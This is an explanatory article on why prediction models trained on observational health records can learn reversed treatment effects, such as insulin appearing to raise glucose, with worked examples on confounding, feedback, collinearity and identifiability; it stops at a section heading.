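# Why predictive models trained on observational data can learn reversed causal directions, and how to test a model's causal validity

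## What does it mean for a prediction model to get cause and effect backwards?

A prediction model uses past cases to estimate something not yet known, such as a patient's blood sugar an hour from now. Many medical prediction models learn from records of ordinary care. Clinicians and engineers may also want to use these models to predict what would happen if a patient took more or less of a drug. A model can forecast well and still be wrong about the drug's effect. In the worst case, it predicts that a treatment moves the outcome in the opposite direction from its real effect, an error known as a sign reversal.

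The usual example is insulin, which lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes take large doses when they eat, because meals raise glucose, and extra doses when their glucose is already high. In their records, a large dose therefore often comes just before a rise in glucose. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024) warn in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* that a model fitted to such records may learn that insulin causes the rise.

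Models trained on real patients' records have made this mistake. Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023), in *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trained a neural network on the records of 18 people. It predicted glucose more accurately than the two simulators they compared it with, yet their analysis showed that insulin raised its glucose predictions overall. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, tested for the mistake more directly, using records from 25 people. At moments of high glucose, they added an extra dose of insulin to the model's input and counted the result as a pass if the forecast fell or did not change. Even their own network passed in a median of only 85% of cases, although they had trained it to stay close to equations in which insulin can only lower glucose. A network that ignored insulin altogether would have scored 100%, because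 the extra dose would not have changed its forecast.

Records like these are *observational data*, meaning they show what happened when people chose treatments for their own reasons, with no random assignment. The *treatment policy* is the rule, written or unwritten, by which clinicians, patients or devices made those choices. The networks are *sequence models*, which predict later entries of a time-ordered record from earlier ones. They are also black boxes, meaning their thousands of fitted numbers do not individually stand for anything a physiologist could name. In a mechanistic model, a researcher writes equations for the body and can fix in advance that the insulin term lowers glucose, but an ordinary black-box model has no such constraint.

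### Seeing and doing

The underlying distinction is between observing that something had a certain value and making it have that value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it a notation. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of outcome Y among the cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x from outside the system, which is an *intervention*. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) uses the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. Its sales data cover earlier occasions when the price was high, but the price was high then for a reason, and that reason may also have changed how customers behaved.

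A small invented example shows how far apart the two quantities can lie. Take 200 hours from one person's diary. The person took insulin in 100 of them, and 90 of those hours included a meal. In the 100 hours without insulin only 10 included a meal. Suppose that glucose rises in 60% of meal hours with insulin and 90% of meal hours without it. When there is no meal, it rises in 10% of hours with insulin and 30% without. Insulin helps in both situations. But now count the rises:

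- Among the hours with insulin, glucose rose in 54 + 1 = 55 out of 100. Among the hours without, it rose in 9 + 27 = 36 out of 100. That is seeing, and insulin looks harmful.
- Had the person taken insulin in all 200 hours and eaten exactly the same meals, glucose would have risen in 60 + 10 = 70 of them, or 35%. With no insulin at all it would have risen in 90 + 30 = 120, or 60%. That is doing, and insulin helps a good deal.

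A forecaster given the dose but not the meal would be right to predict a rise more often after insulin, and its value for P(rise | insulin) would be correct. The mistake is to interpret that value as P(rise | do(insulin)).

*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) reports the same gap in a more realistic setting, a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes in which a pump's software adjusts the insulin. When the software controlled the insulin, more insulin was correlated with higher glucose afterwards (about 0.45). When Namazi and Shakeri changed the insulin plan themselves and held the person's history and meals fixed, more insulin was correlated with lower glucose (about −0.9).

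Pearl argues that observational data alone, however plentiful, cannot answer a question about doing. He also shows that such data can sometimes suffice when someone adds assumptions about what causes what, but ordinary training adds no such assumptions. In a recent version of Pearl's scheme, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, the standard way of training a predictor, at the level of seeing. It places bandit algorithms, which learn by trying out actions, one level higher.

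### Why a treatment and an outcome go together in the records

A *treatment effect* is the difference in outcome between giving a treatment and not giving it, with everything before the treatment the same. If a person's blood glucose would be 150 mg/dL with an extra unit of insulin and 180 without it, the effect is −30 mg/dL. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment, so researchers have to estimate the effect by comparing different people, or the same person at different times, and these comparisons can be misleading.

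An association between X and Y can arise because X causes Y. The preprint of *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) lists the other possible explanations: Y may cause X, something else may cause both, or the association may come from how cases got into the data.

*Confounding* occurs when two things are associated because they share a common cause. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give the example of smoking in pregnancy and infant deaths. Women who smoke while pregnant also differ from those who don't in diet, alcohol use and access to prenatal care, all of which affect the baby's risk of death. The raw difference in deaths between the two groups therefore combines the effect of smoking with the effects of these other factors.

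*Confounding by indication* is the medical form of the problem, in which patients get a treatment because they already need it. The journal version of *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model built from the primary care records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a given blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model predicts a 15% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Changing only the medication entry from yes to no lowers the predicted risk to 11%, but this is not a reason for her to stop taking the medication. A likely explanation is that people on the medication had a history of hypertension, which raises their risk and is not included in the model.

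In *reverse causation*, the outcome, or an early sign of it, causes the treatment. For example, an insulin pump may deliver more insulin because glucose has begun to climb. In time-ordered data, reverse causation overlaps with confounding. Glucose at six o'clock is an early sign of glucose at seven, and it is also a common cause of the six o'clock dose and the seven o'clock reading. The misleading association between dose and later glucose is the same under either description.

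The way patients are selected for a dataset can also reverse the sign of an association. Van Geloven and colleagues cite models built only from heart patients, in which obese patients had a lower risk of death than other patients. Obesity is a major cause of heart disease, so the patients who developed it without being obese may well have had another, more dangerous cause, which gaining weight would not remove.

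### Three errors that share a name

People who say that a model has the causal direction backwards may mean any of three things.

A model that gets cause and effect backwards may get the sign of an effect wrong, as when it predicts that insulin raises glucose, or it may rank treatments in the wrong order. Zou and colleagues ran one model forward with no carbohydrate, with 50 grams and with 100 grams, and it predicted the highest average glucose with no carbohydrate. Here the order was wrong because the sign was wrong, but a model can also get the order wrong when the signs are right. For example, it may correctly predict that each of two drugs lowers blood pressure but wrongly predict that the weaker one lowers it more.

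The third meaning concerns which variable causes which. Pearl's example is the difference between "mud causes rain" and "rain causes mud". A plain forecaster doesn't really specify a causal direction, because it only maps a history to a forecast, and the same mapping is compatible with many different causal structures. A model with the right causal directions can still learn the wrong sign, as the hybrid model that had carbohydrate lowering glucose did. Zou and colleagues had taken its causal structure, meaning which quantities may influence which, from an established physiological simulator. Carbohydrate could influence glucose in that model and glucose could not cause eating, but training on the records still gave carbohydrate's influence the wrong sign.

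### What the model does and what the body does

A *counterfactual simulation* runs a model on the same history with a different treatment written in. The result primarily describes the model, and Zhang and colleagues specify that their added doses characterize how the models behave. Judging whether a model is right requires independent knowledge of what the added dose would have done to the person. The direction of insulin's effect is well established, but for many treatments the effect is what the model's user hoped to learn.

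A well-fitted model can also produce a "wrong" simulation. The 11% for the woman without medication may be a good estimate of the risk among women like her who were not taking any. The error arises when the reader treats it as a prediction of what changing her medication would do.

### Sign, order and size

*Causal validity* is agreement between a model's counterfactual simulations and what the intervention would really do. It comes in three strengths. Namazi and Shakeri define them by comparing a true effect with a predicted one:

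true effect = glucose under the changed plan − glucose under the original plan

predicted effect = forecast under the changed plan − forecast under the original plan

Agreement in sign means the two differences are both positive or both negative. Agreement in order means the model ranks several plans as their true effects would. Agreement in size means the two differences are close in mg/dL. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how a forecaster can pass one test and fail another.

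| | Effect of 1 extra unit (mg/dL) | Effect of 2 extra units (mg/dL) | Sign | Order of the two doses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | −20 | −40 | | | |
| Forecaster A | −30 | −15 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Forecaster B | −5 | −10 | right | right | wrong |
| Forecaster C | +10 | +5 | wrong | right | wrong |

Forecaster C ranks the two doses correctly but gets the sign of both effects wrong. The error appears only when "no extra insulin" is included as an option, so a ranking test that omits the option of doing nothing can miss a sign reversal.

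How causally valid a model must be depends on its use. Zou and colleagues argue that the size of an effect often can't be determined, because sleep, stress and many other things that affect glucose go unmeasured, but that the signs and order of effects are often known in advance. For example, we can know that a whole birthday cake raises glucose more than a small salad without knowing exactly how much either raises it. They use this kind of knowledge to penalize wrong rankings during training. But getting the sign and order right may not be enough to choose a dose. In the simulator, a classical statistical forecaster predicted the direction of an added insulin dose's effect correctly about 86% of the time and ranked the doses fairly well. Yet its choice of the best of fourteen options matched the simulator's in 6% of episodes, about the same as choosing at random.

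### Forecasting and choosing

A reversed model can still be useful for forecasting. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of models that follow patients over time, distinguishes forecasting what will happen under the care patients actually get from estimating what would happen under different care. A forecast of the first kind can take the current treatment policy as given. If patients keep taking insulin with meals, a dose remains a good sign that a meal is coming, and a forecasting model can use it. Hospitals can use such forecasts to plan beds, and glucose monitors can use them to trigger alarms, though the alarms may be less reliable around treatment. Namazi and Shakeri found that, at a comparable rate of false alarms, forecasting models gave timely warning of 50% of low-glucose episodes that began soon after an insulin dose and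 68% of the others. They do not attribute that gap to reversed effects.

A forecast may no longer hold when it is used to choose treatments, because the choice changes the policy under which the forecast was made. A well-known model of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a low risk. This was a reasonable forecast under current care, and according to van Geloven and colleagues, the risk was probably low because hospitals had been treating those patients intensively. But the model was meant to find low-risk patients who could stay at home, and sending the asthma patients home would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

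Hernán and colleagues give the example of heart failure, where a previous hospital stay may help predict death, but nobody would stop admitting patients to save lives. They argue that a predictive algorithm can show that a decision is needed, but not which decision to take. They make an exception for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, where a program can play out any move and observe the result, which it can't do with patients. Conversely, *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a correctly identified causal effect does not guarantee useful predictions for individuals.

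Checking a model's accuracy again once it is in use does not show whether decisions based on it help patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows, and keeps the therapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the therapy, even though their tumors respond better to radiation. Without it they die even sooner, and the model separates long from short survivors better than before. Treatment was not one of the model's inputs, so the model could not have reversed the sign of a treatment effect, but the decision based on it was still harmful. The researchers also prove that,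 in the simple setting they analyze, if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start to act on it, then acting on it has changed no outcomes, and the model was of no use for the decision.

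## Why does training for accurate prediction reward the reversed direction?

Training a forecaster means adjusting its parameters to make its forecasts as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, usually by minimizing the average squared error. The forecast that minimizes this error is the average outcome among recorded cases with the same inputs. This average describes the recorded cases and doesn't depend on what would have happened under a different dose. If a reversed effect gives smaller errors than the true one, training will move toward the reversed effect, and a better training method will only get there faster.

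A model with a reversed effect can fit the data as well as one with the true effect, or better, for at least five reasons, and several of them often occur together in real records. They call for different remedies. For example, more data helps with one of them but not with most of the others. The examples below use straight-line models, which a reader can check by hand. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, no curve predicts better than a straight line, so a neural network with unlimited data would learn the same slopes.

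### A need that the record leaves out

Suppose that patients differ in how much they need a drug, and that clinicians can see this need but do not write it down. Call the need N, the dose U and the outcome Y, where a higher Y is worse:

U = N + e

Y = 2N − U + noise

Each unit of need raises the outcome by 2 and each unit of the drug lowers it by 1, so the treatment effect is −1. The term e is the part of the dose due to factors unrelated to need, such as a doctor's habits or rounding to a whole tablet. N has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, and N, e and the noise are independent.

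A forecaster that sees only the dose predicts Y as b × U. The slope b with the smallest squared error is the covariance of Y and U divided by the variance of U:

b = (2 − (1 + Var(e))) / (1 + Var(e)) = 2 / (1 + Var(e)) − 1

If doses follow need closely, with Var(e) = 0.25, the best slope is +0.6. Patients on higher doses do have worse outcomes, and the forecaster has correctly learned this association.

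A forecaster that reverses the effect has a much lower prediction error than one that gets it right. Excluding unpredictable noise, the expected squared error for a slope b is 4 − 4(1 + b) + 1.25(1 + b)². A forecaster with the true slope of −1 has an error of 4, one that ignores the dose has an error of 1.25, and the reversed forecaster has an error of 0.8. A training run that started at the true slope would therefore immediately move away from it.

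| Var(e) | Best slope on the dose (true effect −1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.25 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.6 |
| 19 | −0.9 |

The slope is zero at Var(e) = 1, where habit accounts for as much of the variation in dose as need does. At higher values, the slope has the right sign but is still too small. Records from careful clinicians are therefore the most misleading, because the more closely doses match need, the more strongly they indicate how ill the patient was.

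The obvious remedy is to record the need, but a rough measurement may not be enough. Suppose that the chart includes a severity score M = N + m, where m is an independent measurement error, and that the forecaster now sees both the score and the dose. With Var(e) still at 0.25, the best coefficient on the dose becomes

8 / (5 + 1/Var(m)) − 1

| Error variance of the score, Var(m) | Best coefficient on the dose (true effect −1) |
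|---|---|
| no score recorded | +0.60 |
| 1 | +0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.47 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

If half of the variation in the score is error, more than half of the reversal remains. The forecaster gets the sign of the drug's effect right only if more than three quarters of the variation reflects real need. At an error variance of 0.1, that share is about 91%, but the forecaster's estimate is still less than half of the drug's actual effect. Adding more patients does not change these numbers.

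The calculation assumes that clinicians judged need better than the score does. If they had set the dose from the score alone, adjusting for the score would remove the bias, because any remaining variation in dose would be unrelated to need. The record has to include whatever the clinicians acted on, which may be how pale a patient looks or something a relative said.

### An outcome that drives the dose

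When glucose drives the insulin dose, the two form a loop. In a simplified version of it, y is glucose above its target, u is the insulin dose, and both settle within the same time step:

y = G u + v (the body)

u = K y + r (the dosing rule)

G is the true effect of insulin and v is everything else that moves glucose, such as meals. K is how strongly the rule responds to glucose. The term r is variation in the dose that comes from outside the loop, for example because someone tried a different setting. Solving the two equations gives

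y = (G r + v) / (1 − GK)

u = (r + K v) / (1 − GK)

The denominators cancel when we divide the covariance of y and u by the variance of u, so the slope of glucose on insulin is

(G Var(r) + K Var(v)) / (Var(r) + K² Var(v)) = w G + (1 − w)(1/K)

where w = Var(r) / (Var(r) + K² Var(v)).

The slope is a weighted average of the true effect, G, and 1/K, the inverse of the dosing rule. If the rule gives one unit for every 50 mg/dL, each extra unit in the record indicates a glucose level 50 mg/dL higher. When a treatment is given as a correction, 1/K always has the opposite sign to G. For example, people give more of a glucose-lowering drug when glucose is high, so G is negative and K is positive.

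Suppose that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, the rule gives 0.02 units per mg/dL, and v has a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL. If r has a standard deviation of half a unit, w is 0.2 and the slope is −6 + 40 = +34. The slope turns negative only if the outside variation has a standard deviation above about 1.3 units. With no outside variation, the slope is exactly +50, whatever effect insulin has. Every point then lies on the line y = 50u, so the forecaster makes no errors even though it has learned nothing about insulin's effect.

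Control engineers have worked on this problem, which they call *closed-loop identification*, for more than half a century. The task is to work out how a system responds to its input from data recorded while a controller was adjusting that input. *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback* (Anderson and Gevers, 1982) cites work going back to 1968. It covers the case where the feedback rule is unknown, for instance because the controller is a human operator, and nobody can add a measurable test signal. Anyone working with old hospital records is in much the same position.

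Data of this kind are common because engineers often can't switch the controller off. Enqvist's lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, list systems that are unstable without control, factories where a special experiment would cost too much, and systems with built-in feedback. The slides give the weighted average above separately for each frequency in the signals. In one example with 10,000 samples, a model that had the right structure for the system but didn't describe the disturbance gave a biased answer.

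The bias can look like a precise result. In Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), also with 10,000 measurements, a standard method for estimating how the system responds at each frequency produces a peak that the true system does not have, and reports low uncertainty for it. According to the solutions, the peak could have misled someone who didn't already know the true system. Confidence intervals of this kind measure scatter, and with more data they shrink around the wrong value.

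Engineers also know when feedback does no harm. The prediction-error method fits a model that forecasts each output from earlier inputs and outputs. According to Enqvist, it converges to the true system if the model is flexible enough to describe both the system and the disturbance, and if the data are informative enough, for instance because an outside signal varied the input. This works because earlier doses were set in response to earlier disturbances, which may partly persist. If the model forecasts the part that persists, the remaining error comes only from a new disturbance, which could not have influenced any earlier dose.

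A sequence model given a long history of glucose and insulin resembles the flexible models for which this result holds, so feedback alone need not reverse the effects in a model that forecasts one step ahead. The problem returns if the person or device setting the dose used information missing from the record, or if the dose rarely departed from the rule.

Using a neural network does not change this. In *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) point out that a network trained to compute the output from the measured inputs, ignoring the controller, can fail to learn the true system even with infinite data. This is because the same noise reaches the measured output and, through the controller, the input.

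Their own method uses the controller's known equations. *On simplification of Dual-Youla approach for closed-loop identification* (Sugie and Maruta, 2020) tests another method that does so, on a simulated device that holds a steel ball in the air with a magnet. Over 100 simulated datasets, this method gave better models than two standard methods that ignored the controller, and its estimates showed no significant bias even when it used the equations of a different controller. An insulin pump's software could supply such equations, but the habits of staff on a hospital ward are much harder to write down.

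### Planned doses that had already reacted

Some forecasting models take planned treatments as an input, so that a user can ask what would happen under another plan. Training data usually doesn't include plans, so during training the input instead contains the doses people received during the forecast period. Those doses depended on what happened in that period, including the outcome the model has to forecast.

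The insulin numbers from above show the effect. Suppose that a person's glucose at 1 pm, y₁, varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, and that nothing known at noon helps to predict it. The person then takes a dose in response, and the dose acts over the next hour:

u₁ = 0.02 y₁ + r

y₂ = 0.9 y₁ − 30 u₁ + noise

A model that forecasts the 2 pm reading at 1 pm sees both y₁ and u₁. With enough data it finds the right coefficient of −30, because r varies the dose independently of glucose. A model that makes the same forecast at noon gets u₁ through its planned-treatment input but can't see y₁, which hasn't happened yet. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for r, the variance of the dose is 1.25, and the best slope on the dose is

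−30 + (0.9 × 0.02 × 2,500) / 1.25 = −30 + 36 = +6

The records, the person and the treatment policy are the same in both cases, yet one model gets the sign right and the other reverses it. The noon model is even further off for the 1 pm reading. Its best slope on the dose is +40, although the person took the dose after that reading, so the dose cannot have changed it.

Predicting high glucose from a large correction dose is sound as a forecast. Anyone who knew at noon that a person would take a large correction dose at 1 pm would expect high glucose at 1 pm, because people take correction doses when their glucose is high. But when a user types in a dose of their own choosing, the dose is no longer evidence of high glucose, and the model still responds as if it were.

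A longer or richer history does not solve the problem, because the missing variable lies in the future. Longer forecasts worsen it because they include more doses that reacted to events after the forecast began. Adding planned meals as an input removes part of the error, since a dose at 1 pm often just means lunch at 1 pm. A more thorough remedy is to simulate one step at a time, producing a value for y₁ before applying u₁. G-computation is based on this idea, but it requires its own assumptions.

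### Inputs that move together

Sometimes the data contain no hidden cause and still cannot settle the direction. Let x₁ be the carbohydrate in a meal and x₂ the insulin taken for it, in units chosen so that

y = x₁ − x₂

Now suppose the person always doses by the same ratio, x₂ = 1.5 x₁. Every recorded outcome then equals −0.5 x₁, and any pair of coefficients (b₁, b₂) with b₁ + 1.5 b₂ = −0.5 fits perfectly. The true pair (1, −1) fits, but so does (−2, +1), which has both signs reversed. The two models make identical forecasts for every meal in the record. Their forecasts differ only when the ratio changes, as in a counterfactual simulation of a meal without insulin or insulin without a meal.

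Since the errors are tied, something other than the data determines which pair training arrives at. It may be the random starting values or weight decay, a common safeguard against overfitting that penalizes large coefficients. Among all the pairs that fit, weight decay favors the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, about (−0.15, −0.23). Insulin has the right sign in that pair, but carbohydrate appears to lower glucose, even though there is no confounding.

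People rarely follow the ratio exactly. Suppose that the insulin dose departs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the outcome includes noise with a variance of 1. The fully reversed pair then adds only 0.04 to the unavoidable squared error of 1, so a model can be badly wrong about both effects and lose almost no accuracy. With 100 meals, the ordinary least-squares estimate of the insulin coefficient has a standard error of about 1 and comes out positive roughly one time in six. With 10,000 meals, the standard error is about 0.1 and the estimate is practically certain to have the correct sign. More data therefore help in this case, as long as the dose sometimes departs from the ratio.

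A strict feedback rule creates the same kind of tie between a dose and the reading that prompted it. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, works through a system in which the next output depends on the current output and the current input, while the input is always a fixed multiple of the output. With the insulin numbers, the truth is

next y = 0.9 y − 30 u, where u = 0.02 y

The recorded data show only the combined result, next y = 0.3 y plus noise. The equation next y = −0.3 y + 30 u gives exactly the same forecasts as the true equation, but its insulin effect has the opposite sign and the same size. Even a longer record can't distinguish the two equations.

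Pelckmans then shows that the answer becomes unique if the controller switches between two rules. Suppose the person starts to correct half as strongly, with u = 0.01 y. The true equation now gives 0.6 y for the next reading and the reversed one gives zero, so the new data rule out the reversed equation. Differences in practice between clinics, or changes in a patient's routine, can provide this information, but only if the rule did not change for a reason that also affects the outcome, such as an illness.

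### Care and record-keeping left out of the model

The pneumonia model that predicted a low risk of death for people with asthma came from a mid-1990s project by researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, who hoped to save money by treating low-risk patients at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used data from 9,847 patients to train a program that learns if-then rules, then tested it on another 4,352.

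The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients whom the rules labeled low risk. One set of rules achieved this, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 test patients (35%) it labeled low risk. But every patient in the data had been in the hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues state that their approach assumes low-risk patients would die no more often at home, and the accuracy of the rules does not test that assumption.

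Changing the learning method did not help either. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the same patients and found that the methods' error rates differed by less than one percentage point. They wanted researchers to validate the predictions before use, preferably in randomized trials.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) later reported that the rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern in one of the project's datasets. The paper attributed the pattern to intensive care, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma directly there.

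Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. But the team decided not to use the networks on patients, because it reasoned that they must have learned the asthma pattern too and might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could change that model's weight for asthma.

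A little algebra shows how the sign flips. Let a be the extra risk of death from asthma when care is equal, c the reduction in risk from intensive care, and d the difference between the shares of patients with and without asthma who get that care. If intensive care helps everyone equally, the difference in deaths between the two groups is

a − c × d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthma adds 10 percentage points of risk and intensive care removes 20, and that 80% of patients with asthma get intensive care, compared with 20% of other patients. The risk for patients with asthma minus the risk for other patients is then 10 − 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −2 percentage points. Asthma looks protective whenever the risk it adds is smaller than the risk intensive care removes multiplied by the difference between the two groups' rates of intensive care.

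Unlike a hidden need, the care comes after the asthma and partly because of it, so asthma may actually lower a patient's risk under the hospital's existing policy. Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, therefore calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. Sending patients home removes the term c × d and leaves them with the extra 10 points.

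The intensive-care explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. An earlier set of slides, *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The 46 variables in the pneumonia data include neither admission to intensive care nor how long a patient waited before seeking help, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

Caruana and colleagues trained a new model, built from separate curves that a person can inspect, on the same 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that patients with lung disease or chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before editing the model. Such edits depend on someone recognizing that a pattern is implausible. Deleting a suspicious variable and retraining may not be enough,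 because they note that this changes the curves for correlated variables.

Hospital record-keeping can create similar patterns. The pneumonia database used zero for both normal and unrecorded values, and heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients. The new model gave a lower risk to patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy. Some inputs may also reflect how patients responded to early treatment. Cooper and colleagues describe the inputs as findings at initial presentation, but the database defined them as the most abnormal values in the first 48 hours in the hospital.

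Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well a doctor's decision to order a test predicts survival, regardless of the test's result. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, covering 272 kinds of laboratory test, to predict who would be alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Most of these were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22, including cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine checkups, were associated with a lower risk.

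They then compared the result of a test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either one improved the prediction. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. This is because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

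Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, each with a single kind of test, so the 68% does not mean that timing would predict survival better than test results in a full model with diagnoses and drugs. Some test results also follow the body's daily rhythm. Whether the patient was in the hospital or at a clinic explained part, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. The hour still helps predict survival, although no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of surviving.

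The amount of data per patient carries the same kind of signal. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those whom anesthesiologists had classed as severely ill had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data, as is natural when training a sequence model, will therefore select the sicker ones.

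Record-keeping can make one treatment look better than another. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) gives the example of albumin and crystalloids, two fluids used to treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Albumin costs more, so hospitals are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when they use it. Among patients treated with crystalloids, only the most severe cases get the code. A model trained on patients with the code would compare ordinary albumin patients with the sickest crystalloid patients, and would overestimate the benefit of albumin.

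Filling in missing values does not fully remove such signals. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a model trained on cancer patients' blood tests. A separate neural network first estimates the missing values. Doctors had often ordered the tests because they already suspected a problem, and the prediction model could still partly recover which tests they had ordered.

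## When can recorded data alone reveal the right direction?

A treatment effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it. This means that every causal explanation that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data must give the same effect. If two such explanations give different effects, neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model will show which is correct.

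### Different explanations of the same data

Let A be the dose of a drug and B a score for how ill the patient is. Suppose that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, that the variance is 1 for the dose and 5 for the score, and that their covariance is 2. Patients on higher doses are therefore more ill. At least three explanations produce exactly these numbers (H has a variance of 1, and some noise variances are rounded):

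| Explanation | Equations | Effect of one more unit of the drug on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The drug makes patients worse | B = 2A + noise (variance 1) | +2 |
| Sicker patients get more of a useless drug | A = 0.4B + noise (variance 0.2) | 0 |
| The drug works, but patients with a hidden need H get more of it | A = 0.96H + noise (variance 0.08); B = −A + 3.125H + noise (variance 0.23) | −1 |

The means, variances and covariance describe a pair of normal variables completely, so any dataset is equally probable under all three explanations. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, give the rule for reversing the causal direction. If B = αA + noise, then A = βB + noise fits just as well, where β = α × Var(A) / Var(B).

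Models are often trained by maximum likelihood, which selects the model that makes the data most probable. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) points out that this criterion cannot distinguish between causal models that can produce the same distributions, even with a very large sample. The problem extends beyond normal variables. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that a causal model in either direction can fit any joint distribution of two discrete variables, such as whether patients took a drug and whether they recovered.

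Recorded data can reveal the direction under some assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Suppose B is a curved function of A plus noise unrelated to A. A curve that predicts B from A then leaves errors unrelated to A, while a curve that predicts A from B usually leaves errors that vary with B. Mooij and colleagues tested this idea on 100 pairs of variables with known directions, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods chose the right direction in 63% of cases (±10 points), compared with 50% for guessing.

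These methods assume no hidden common cause, no feedback and no selection of cases. Mooij and colleagues note that epidemiologists often already know the direction and need to find out whether a hidden common cause explains the association, which they do not claim their methods can do. Insulin is such a case, since we already know that it acts on glucose.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the problem is general. They describe a system with a *structural causal model*, in which one equation for each observed variable sets its value from other variables and unobserved background factors. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x. The model can therefore be used to answer questions about seeing (what we observe), doing (what happens under an intervention)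 and imagining (what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment).

The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every structural causal model, the answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

When a system's variables depend on one another, observational data alone never determines the effects of interventions. For any such system, the proof constructs a rival in which a single hidden variable sets every observed variable, and the observed variables have no influence on each other. The rival produces the same observational data as the real system, but intervening on one variable does not change the others. For a diabetes diary, the hidden variable would fix the meals, doses and readings together, so an extra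 dose would have no effect. This is absurd as physiology, but rejecting it requires knowledge from outside the diary. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves the same result and describes it as a way of stating that correlation never implies causation without assumptions.

The theorem still applies to larger neural networks. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a family of networks that can represent any structural causal model with finitely many discrete values and no loops. They prove that a network from this family can match the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. The family also includes a network that gives the right answers, but training on observational data gives no reason to choose it over the others that fit.

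Bareinboim and colleagues stress that recorded data can still support causal conclusions with added assumptions. A common way to state them is with a *causal diagram*, which shows which variables may directly influence which others and where hidden common causes may exist. Given a diagram, Xia and colleagues' algorithm searches for two networks that fit both the diagram and the data, one with the largest possible effect and one with the smallest. If the two effects are equal, the effect is identifiable. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same recorded history but predict different results from interventions, and measures how much more than the observations is needed to tell them apart.

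### What time order adds

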